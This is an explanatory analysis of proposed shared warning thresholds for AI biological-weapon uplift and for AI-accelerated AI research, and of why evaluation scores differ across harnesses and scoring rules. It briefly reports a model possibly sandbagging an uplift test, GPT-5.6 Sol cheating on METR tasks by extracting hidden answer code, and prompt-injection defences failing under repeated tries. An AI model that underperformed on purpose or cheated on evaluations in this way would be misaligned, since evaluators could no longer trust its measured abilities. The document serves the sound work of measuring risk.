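Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Some stages depend mainly on information, and others on materials, equipment or tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. The attack fails if any stage fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

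Suppose an attack has four stages, of which the first is planning, and an untrained person has a 40, 10, 10 and 50 per cent chance of completing them (these numbers are invented):

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If an AI model doubles the chance of good planning to 80 per cent, the overall chance of success also doubles, to 1 in 250. But even perfect planning would raise it only to 1 in 200, because nearly all attempts would still fail at later steps. A test of planning alone could therefore show a large improvement while the danger stayed low.

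The example also shows why "twice as likely to succeed" is a poor trigger by itself. Better planning alone meets it here, but raises the overall chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count only improvements at the stages that hold attackers back.

This reassurance does not hold if a model helps at every stage, or if the attacker already has practical skills. Doubling all four chances makes the attack 16 times as likely to succeed, or about 1 in 31. If someone has an 80 per cent chance at the third stage instead of 10, better planning raises the overall chance from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent, eight times the gain for the untrained person. Some stages can also be completed by more than one route. With three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

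The practical barriers may also weaken over time. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Both suggest that developers should regularly measure the practical stages, but most existing tests cover knowledge.

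### What the tests cover

The table compares the main kinds of indicator. An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who don't.

| Indicator | Who has used it | Saturated? | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | OpenAI, among others | Yes | Only with access to the questions |
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers | No, but models score well above experts | Yes, with access to the questions |
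| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | No | Not without OpenAI's co-operation |
| Written uplift trials | Anthropic | Not applicable | No, the method is not standardised |
| Laboratory uplift trial | Active Site, a non-profit | No, few participants succeed | Yes, but it takes months and a laboratory |

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to a common measure. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent without human help. Developers could use it to track progress, but models would have passed an expert-level warning threshold in 2025.

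It is also unclear whether a warning sign should be based on the score of a model working alone or of people using it. Novices who used AI models scored 28 per cent, about half what the latest models score alone. Part of that gap exists because the novices used older models, but people also fail to get the best results from a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice.

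None of these indicators meets all three criteria that Anterola and colleagues applied to cyber tests. The knowledge tests are the easiest to repeat but cover the stages where further improvement matters least. Anterola and colleagues consider uplift trials the most relevant to the risk, but only Anthropic runs trials that cover a whole attack on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, also listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

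### Just below the signal

In a separate series of trials, Anthropic measured how much its models improved written laboratory protocols. The signal it set in advance was a score twice as high with the model as without it. Anterola and colleagues report a ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, released that November. The ratios seemed to be approaching the signal, but Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

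The apparent rise may be noise. The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each trial has 10 people with the model and 10 without, and that the standard deviation of scores in each group is 40 per cent of the group's average. The 95 per cent interval around 1.97 would then run from about 1.4 to 2.8. Two trials of equally helpful models would differ by at least as much as 1.82 and 1.97 about three times in four. Anthropic would need roughly 800 people in each group to tell those two values apart reliably.

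The fall at Opus 4.6 could also be noise, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, reports that the protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. By this measure, helpfulness fell with Opus 4.6, then rose above its Opus 4.5 level with Mythos Preview.

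A shared trigger would therefore need a minimum number of participants and a rule for handling uncertainty. If the trigger used the measured ratio, a model that exactly doubled people's scores would fail to set it off about half the time. If it used the upper end of the interval, fewer models would be missed. Developers would also have a reason to run larger trials, because small trials have wide intervals, which would set off the trigger more easily.

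The signal of 2 also belongs to a different threshold. Anthropic lists the Opus 4.5 trial under "ASL-4", the level above the safeguards it already had in place against misuse by people with basic training. Anterola and colleagues mention the same figure as a possible common floor at the lower threshold. Developers would need to justify using it there separately, because doubling a novice's score does not create the same danger as doubling an expert's.

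### Testing novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial that ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the laboratory work involved in producing a virus, and the staff who assessed their results did not know which group they were in. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

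Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Too few people succeeded in either group to show whether AI helped. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or could have more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the observed rates, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

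The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On one of the core tasks, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, far smaller than the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks with models of the same generation.

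The trial could overstate the real danger because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It could also understate the danger because a determined attacker might use the models better than the participants did. For example, about 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

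The trial is also weak evidence about current models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of the barrier that the trial measured may already be gone. No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026.

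Such trials cannot keep up with releases, and four new frontier models came out during this one. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. The trial cost $1.9 million, but adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited the participants, so developers could sensibly pool their funding. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it cannot cover models whose weights can be downloaded.

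The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could host this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind will also work with it.

### Estimating the risk of attacks that have not happened

Analysts would have to convert even a precise trial result into a level of danger. For cyberattacks, they can check the expected-harm model against records of real incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero, so analysts have no record from which to estimate how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how much harm follows. They rely instead on expert elicitation, which means structured estimates from specialists.

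The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check such estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results. The ratios below come from dividing the median forecasts.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
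|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

A trigger set at a ratio of 2 would have fired on the whole panel's forecasts but not on the virologists' forecasts, which were furthest from the actual success rates. So the choice of experts could determine whether a warning appears. But the groups were small, and one trial is not enough to show which kind of expert is generally more reliable.

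Respondents also disagreed widely about the overall risk. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. After respondents learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent and the estimates moved closer together. Respondents expected the risk to roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Forecasts like these could help developers agree in advance how to respond to a given trial result.

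Anterola and colleagues outline a future floor based on expert elicitation. Experts would estimate a model's effect at each of the difficult stages, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to produce a range of possible uplift. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of that range exceeded an agreed value, such as 2.

The choice of percentile matters as much as the choice of value. The combined estimate from the laboratory trial was about 1.4, but its 90th percentile is roughly 2.1, assuming a log-normal distribution. Applied to this estimate, the rule would be triggered at the 90th percentile but not at the median. The estimate covers one typical task, not a whole attack, so it cannot show whether the proposed floor would have been triggered. It does show that developers can use such a rule to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

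Developers would also have to choose a scale of harm. The companies' thresholds concern mass casualties, while California's SB-53 counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as catastrophic. A shared minimum that used the companies' wording could therefore miss a danger that the law already covers.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Some developers have dealt with the uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous until they can show otherwise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed this reasoning when they added protections in 2025. Anthropic called its protections for Claude Opus 4 precautionary, and OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical level.

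Developers could turn this practice into a common rule by applying the safeguards for the lower threshold unless agreed tests rule out significant help to novices. Nearly every leading model would probably fall under this rule, so it would not show which ones are more dangerous. But it would bind developers that currently do little testing, because missing evidence would no longer count in their favour. It would also burden legitimate scientists, whose questions the safeguards sometimes block by mistake.

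The safeguards would also need testing. About 90 per cent of the participants Zhang and colleagues surveyed reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

A precautionary rule would at least spare developers from deciding exactly when a model crosses a vaguely worded threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote. It also conceded that its upper threshold, read literally, covered "many models already" because they gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording, which it had done by July.

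Developers would find a precautionary rule harder to accept at the upper threshold because safeguards there cost far more. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold, partly because its assessors found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Assessors at another company might judge the same plans differently, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise to find out who is right.

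## Can developers share a warning sign for AI that speeds up AI research?

AI that speeds up AI research does not lead to one kind of harm, so developers cannot base a test on a specific attack, as they can for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues expect faster progress to make every kind of misuse harder to contain, because defenders would have less time to catch up with each new generation of models. New models might also become harder to understand, which would raise the risk of people losing control of them. Because this has no precedent, analysts have no attempts, success rates or damages to multiply into an estimate of expected harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the pace of AI progress instead.

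Developers can also measure the pace of AI progress without settling whether automating AI research would accelerate it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Eth and Davidson, who explore how better software alone could make AI progress keep accelerating, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably would not accelerate progress. Developers on either side could still agree on what acceleration would look like in the data.

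### Double for a year, or five times for three months

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to make a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must also be able to sustain that pace "for several months".

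Anterola and colleagues compare the two by how much progress each adds beyond the normal trend:

extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × duration

- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Either way, the developer ends up a year ahead of where the trend would have put it. This is true whether capabilities normally grow by a constant amount or by a constant percentage, but it assumes "several" means three. If "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 months of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's.

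The result also assumes that both companies use the same baseline pace. OpenAI uses the pace in 2024. Anthropic used to use the pace from 2018 to 2024, but by April 2026 its policy used the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

The two lines match only at these speeds and durations. A developer that progressed at four times the normal pace for a year would gain 36 months of extra progress. On this reading, that is three times what either line requires, yet the developer would not have reached OpenAI's fivefold pace.

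### The proposed floor

A developer that defines a threshold precisely still needs a way to measure whether a model has reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had defined an earlier version of its threshold quite precisely but had not said how it would measure it.

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor that a developer crosses when a model makes AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose OpenAI's fivefold pace because reaching it takes a more capable model than a lower threshold would, which makes it less demanding for developers. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to be consistent with this floor.

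The rule measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI can also add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. The rule compares a company's newest record-setting model with one it released at least three months earlier.

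Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025. For the baseline, they use the rise from 122 to 138 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year apart:

- pace: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 days × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year
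- baseline: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 days × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year
- ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.66

Mythos Preview therefore stayed well below the floor and would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. Compared with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, the ratio is 3.29, still below five.

But 2.66 is above Anthropic's factor of two, which Anterola and colleagues do not discuss. Anthropic had not necessarily crossed its own threshold, because the company looks at a full year of progress and considers whether AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Over those 134 days, Anthropic gained about 7 months of extra progress, compared with the 12 its threshold implies. At that pace, it would have reached 12 months by about the start of July 2026. The same pace would not have triggered the common floor, however long it lasted.

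The proposed floor would also come later than OpenAI's "High" warning for AI self-improvement, because it corresponds to one of the ways a model can reach Critical, the next level up. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released externally.

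Outsiders who relied on the floor would get no warning in either case. Developers could add a lower warning sign at twice the trend. Reaching it would oblige them to investigate what caused the acceleration before deciding on safeguards.

### How the baseline and the index change the verdict

The same calculation for OpenAI gives a much less alarming result. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, later scored about 167. The gain was 5.3 points in 133 days, or about 14.5 points a year.

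Whether this is fast depends on the baseline. The table uses three baselines that can be calculated from Epoch AI's data. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Baseline | Points a year | Astra's pace relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, from GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to o1 (December 2024) | 21.8 | 0.7 |
| Record-setting reasoning models from all companies, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
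| Record-setting non-reasoning models from all companies, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.3 |

OpenAI's progress was therefore slower than normal, exactly normal, or more than twice as fast as normal. All three ratios are well below five, and only the last exceeds Anthropic's factor of two.

Whether Anthropic crossed the common floor with Mythos Preview could even depend on the choice of baseline. The model's 43.6 points a year are 6.8 times the pace of the non-reasoning models, though this comparison is rough because it mixes Anthropic's scores with public ones. Part of the difference between the baselines arises because Anterola and colleagues' baseline ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classifies as a reasoning model. Their baseline therefore already includes some of the acceleration from reasoning models.

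Anterola and colleagues say the baseline must cover a fixed period, because a moving one would hide a steady acceleration. For example, replacing the non-reasoning trend with the reasoning trend would raise the floor from 32 to 71 points a year. They suggest fitting the baseline to all of a company's scores from either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024, although their example uses just two models.

The result also depends on which version of the index is used. Anthropic combines Epoch AI's data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released 73 days apart, the score rose by 7 points on Anthropic's version and 5 on the public one. Using the same pair of earlier models as the baseline, progress was 2.1 times the baseline on Anthropic's version and 1.6 times on the public one.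 The period is too short for the proposed rule, but the difference shows that two honest assessors could disagree about whether progress had doubled.

Measurement error adds to the problem. For the highest-scoring models, Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals extend roughly 3 points either side of the score. Over three months, an error of 3 points changes the estimated pace by 12 points a year. That could easily decide whether a developer appears to have doubled its pace. It matters much less at five times the baseline, or 82 points a year, which is an argument for a high floor.

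A company can also progress quickly by catching up with its rivals. thezvi suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this may explain part of the change in Anthropic's trend, since the company used to trail OpenAI on the index. Epoch AI's data give this some support. Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points between Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, while the best score from any company rose by 9.4, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain was catching up. Tracking only the best score from any company would remove this effect, but would not show which company was accelerating.

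### What the companies count inside

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such evidence, but they count different things.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 that month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

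On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

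On these figures, agents account for about 76 per cent of all hours worked in OpenAI's research organisation (3.1 ÷ 4.1). This does not mean that OpenAI has automated three times as much of its research as Anthropic, because an agent can run for hours and produce little, and an hour it works under close direction would not count as work it leads. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

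OpenAI's other figures confirm that people still direct much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Here too, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. To compare the two companies, an outside assessor would need the same sample of tasks, the same definition of "leading" and the same judge for both.

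Even a comparable measure of automation would not translate directly into pace. Suppose research consists of tasks that must follow one another, AI completes a share *a* of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Then:

speed relative to before = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

If AI did 26 per cent of the work, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 50 per cent to double the pace, and 80 per cent to make it five times as fast. Real research does not fit the formula neatly, because AI also helps people with the tasks they keep, and experiments may have to wait for computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and doubts that overall progress will keep up with its measures of agents' work.

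The formula does show why developers should not wait for full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on this point, because research could accelerate substantially before AI can replace the researchers. METR also doubts the staff survey Anthropic relied on, because METR's own research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

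OpenAI's tests for the High level offer another kind of internal evidence. They include finding out why the company's experiments failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and training a small language model faster. A rival could run the last test but would need OpenAI's material for the others. thezvi considers the tests insufficient alone but good enough when combined with staff experience.

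These tests also picked up a difference that the index largely missed. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but placed the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, though thezvi notes that the two scored almost the same on OpenAI's own version of the index. A general score can therefore be a poor measure of a model's usefulness for research, even if it tracks overall progress well.

### Late warnings and uncertain causes

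Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their floor is based on past progress. The index measures progress made before the new model is available to help with research, so the pace may increase further once it is. They see this as a reason for every company to be willing to accept the floor. However, it is a very late warning, because by the time it is triggered, the developer has already made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months.

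A developer could also delay the warning by postponing a release. Suppose a new model scores 25 points more than its predecessor from three months earlier. That is about 6.1 times Anthropic's baseline pace of 16.4 points a year. If the company waited another five weeks to release the model, the ratio would fall to 4.4, even though its staff could use the model throughout. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date a model becomes available internally, but companies do not always publish that date, so auditors might need access before release.

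The index cannot show what caused an acceleration either. In a made-up example, a developer normally gains 16 points a year, 8 from added computing power and 8 from better methods. If the gain from computing doubles, the total rises to 24 without any help from AI. But if AI doubles the gain from better methods while computing power stops growing, the total stays at 16 and the index shows no acceleration, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. A fixed historical baseline would miss this second case, but Anthropic's wording could cover it because that wording compares progress with what the company would expect without AI's help.

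Records of computing use would help separate the causes. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the computing used for training and experiments also departed from its trend, and whether scores on tests of AI research improved unusually quickly. The cause may still be unclear. For example, OpenAI found that each of its researchers was running more experiments as they used coding agents more, but the company's available computing had also grown significantly.

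Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress calls for extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. This argument is persuasive for a warning that leads to closer assessment, but less so for one that requires a company to restrict automated research, since that restriction would do little to slow an acceleration caused by new data centres.

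The response would also have to cover more than the newest model. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing, so total computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

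## Do the same tests give comparable results?

Two developers can run the same test on equally capable models and report very different scores. The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose therefore fixes the harness, the token budget and the number of runs. Cases from 2026 show that such conditions can strongly affect scores, and that others, such as the rules for marking answers, can affect them just as much.

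### The harness

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize foundation's set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its "Provider Adapter" harness. The games don't test a dangerous capability, but tests of hacking or research skill also need a harness.

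The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded the reasoning behind each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

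OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products, because it trains its models to work with them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because using the same minimal interface for every company's models makes their results comparable, but it now publishes results from both setups. OpenAI's argument matters because an early-warning indicator should reflect what an attacker could get out of a model, and attackers don't have to use a minimal harness. But if each developer picks the harness that suits its own model, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better software.

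The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9 per cent in the same row as 7.8 per cent for Sol and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. If developers had agreed on a trigger at 90 per cent, only Astra would set it off going by OpenAI's table. Neither Astra nor Opus 5 would set it off with the Standard harness, and both would with the best harness for each model.

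A shared procedure could therefore require two runs, one on a common harness to compare developers and one on the strongest available harness to decide whether the trigger is met. The second run is harder to audit, because a developer that makes little effort to draw out its model's abilities gets a lower score. An independent team could check the result by trying to get a higher score from the same model within a fixed time.

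### Effort, attempts and versions

Users can choose how much Astra reasons before it acts. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than at "low". The run at "low" also cost more than the run at the maximum ($38,166 against $26,098), so a developer that tested only at "low" to save money would have spent more and reported less than a third of the score Astra reached at the maximum.

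OpenAI reports the highest score across the settings it tests. This suits an early-warning indicator because an attacker can also choose the setting. But the best of six results is more likely to be high by chance than the best of two, so developers would have to agree on which settings to test.

The number of attempts affects some models more than others. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Sol solved 55.9 per cent in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If Sol had had an independent 55.9 per cent chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). Most of its failures were evidently on tasks it could rarely or never do, so no simple formula converts a one-attempt score into a four-attempt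 score. Astra's lead is 32 points with one attempt and about 31 with four. If one developer reported a one-attempt score and the other a four-attempt score, the lead could appear as small as 19 points or as large as 43.

Even when a model gets the same score in two runs, it may have solved different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six very hard mathematics problems (13 per cent) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Across both runs, it solved eight different problems (17 per cent).

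The number of attempts also affects the results of safeguard tests. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries could get past defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input) about half the time. If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. Two developers with identical safeguards could therefore report failure rates of 7 and 50 per cent if one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

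Testers also need to know which version of a model they have. OpenAI ran Astra's main cyber tests without the safeguards it uses in production, while the version it released refuses to write exploits that prove a software flaw is real. A test of the released version would therefore reflect Astra's refusals as well as its capability. Testing without safeguards is useful for judging the capability, and testing with them is useful for judging the release, but one developer's result without safeguards is little guide to another's result with them.

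Refusals can change which model is tested. When OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of medical tasks, it used Opus 5 whenever Fable 5.1 refused, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 may partly reflect Opus 5's answers.

### Marking a model that cheats

Scoring rules had the largest effect of all in METR (2026), a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

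| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol's ranking against other models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

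Developers may need different rules for scoring cheating, depending on the danger they are testing for. If a model steals the answer to a software task, its success is weak evidence that it could have done the work. In a cyber test, however, breaking into the scoring system is evidence of hacking skill, and a developer that counted it as a failure would miss that evidence.

Scores also depend on how much of the cheating testers notice. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning because OpenAI provided access to it. If another developer supplied only its model's answers and actions, testers would probably catch less cheating and count successes that they would have rejected for Sol. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

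### How a shared test wears out

Even when every condition is fixed, a test can become less informative over time. SWE-bench Verified, which three members of the Frontier Model Forum cite in connection with cyber risk, consists of 500 repairs to real open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's earlier models did not consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. For instance, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

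Those flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, so their slow progress could partly reflect the test's limits.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect and raise scores. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A developer whose training data contains more of the answers gains an advantage, and outsiders can't correct for it without knowing what that data contains.

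OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but had withdrawn the recommendation by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. One method of review found 200 broken tasks and another found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

That score is too high to come from sound tasks alone. If 27 to 34 per cent of tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give 66 to 73 per cent, so between 8 and 14 points must have come from broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from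 the projects' change histories.

Even a sound test eventually becomes too easy for better models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems that can take a researcher days to solve. According to systems-analysis.ru, its makers completed the original 50 problems on 30 June 2025. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test with a score of 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remained private. The test had lasted about 14 months, less than half the three years an international standard usually takes to develop.

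The benchmark also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and removed seven from Tier 4. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Comparisons between models should therefore be little affected, but a model could cross a trigger set at a fixed score because somebody corrected the test.

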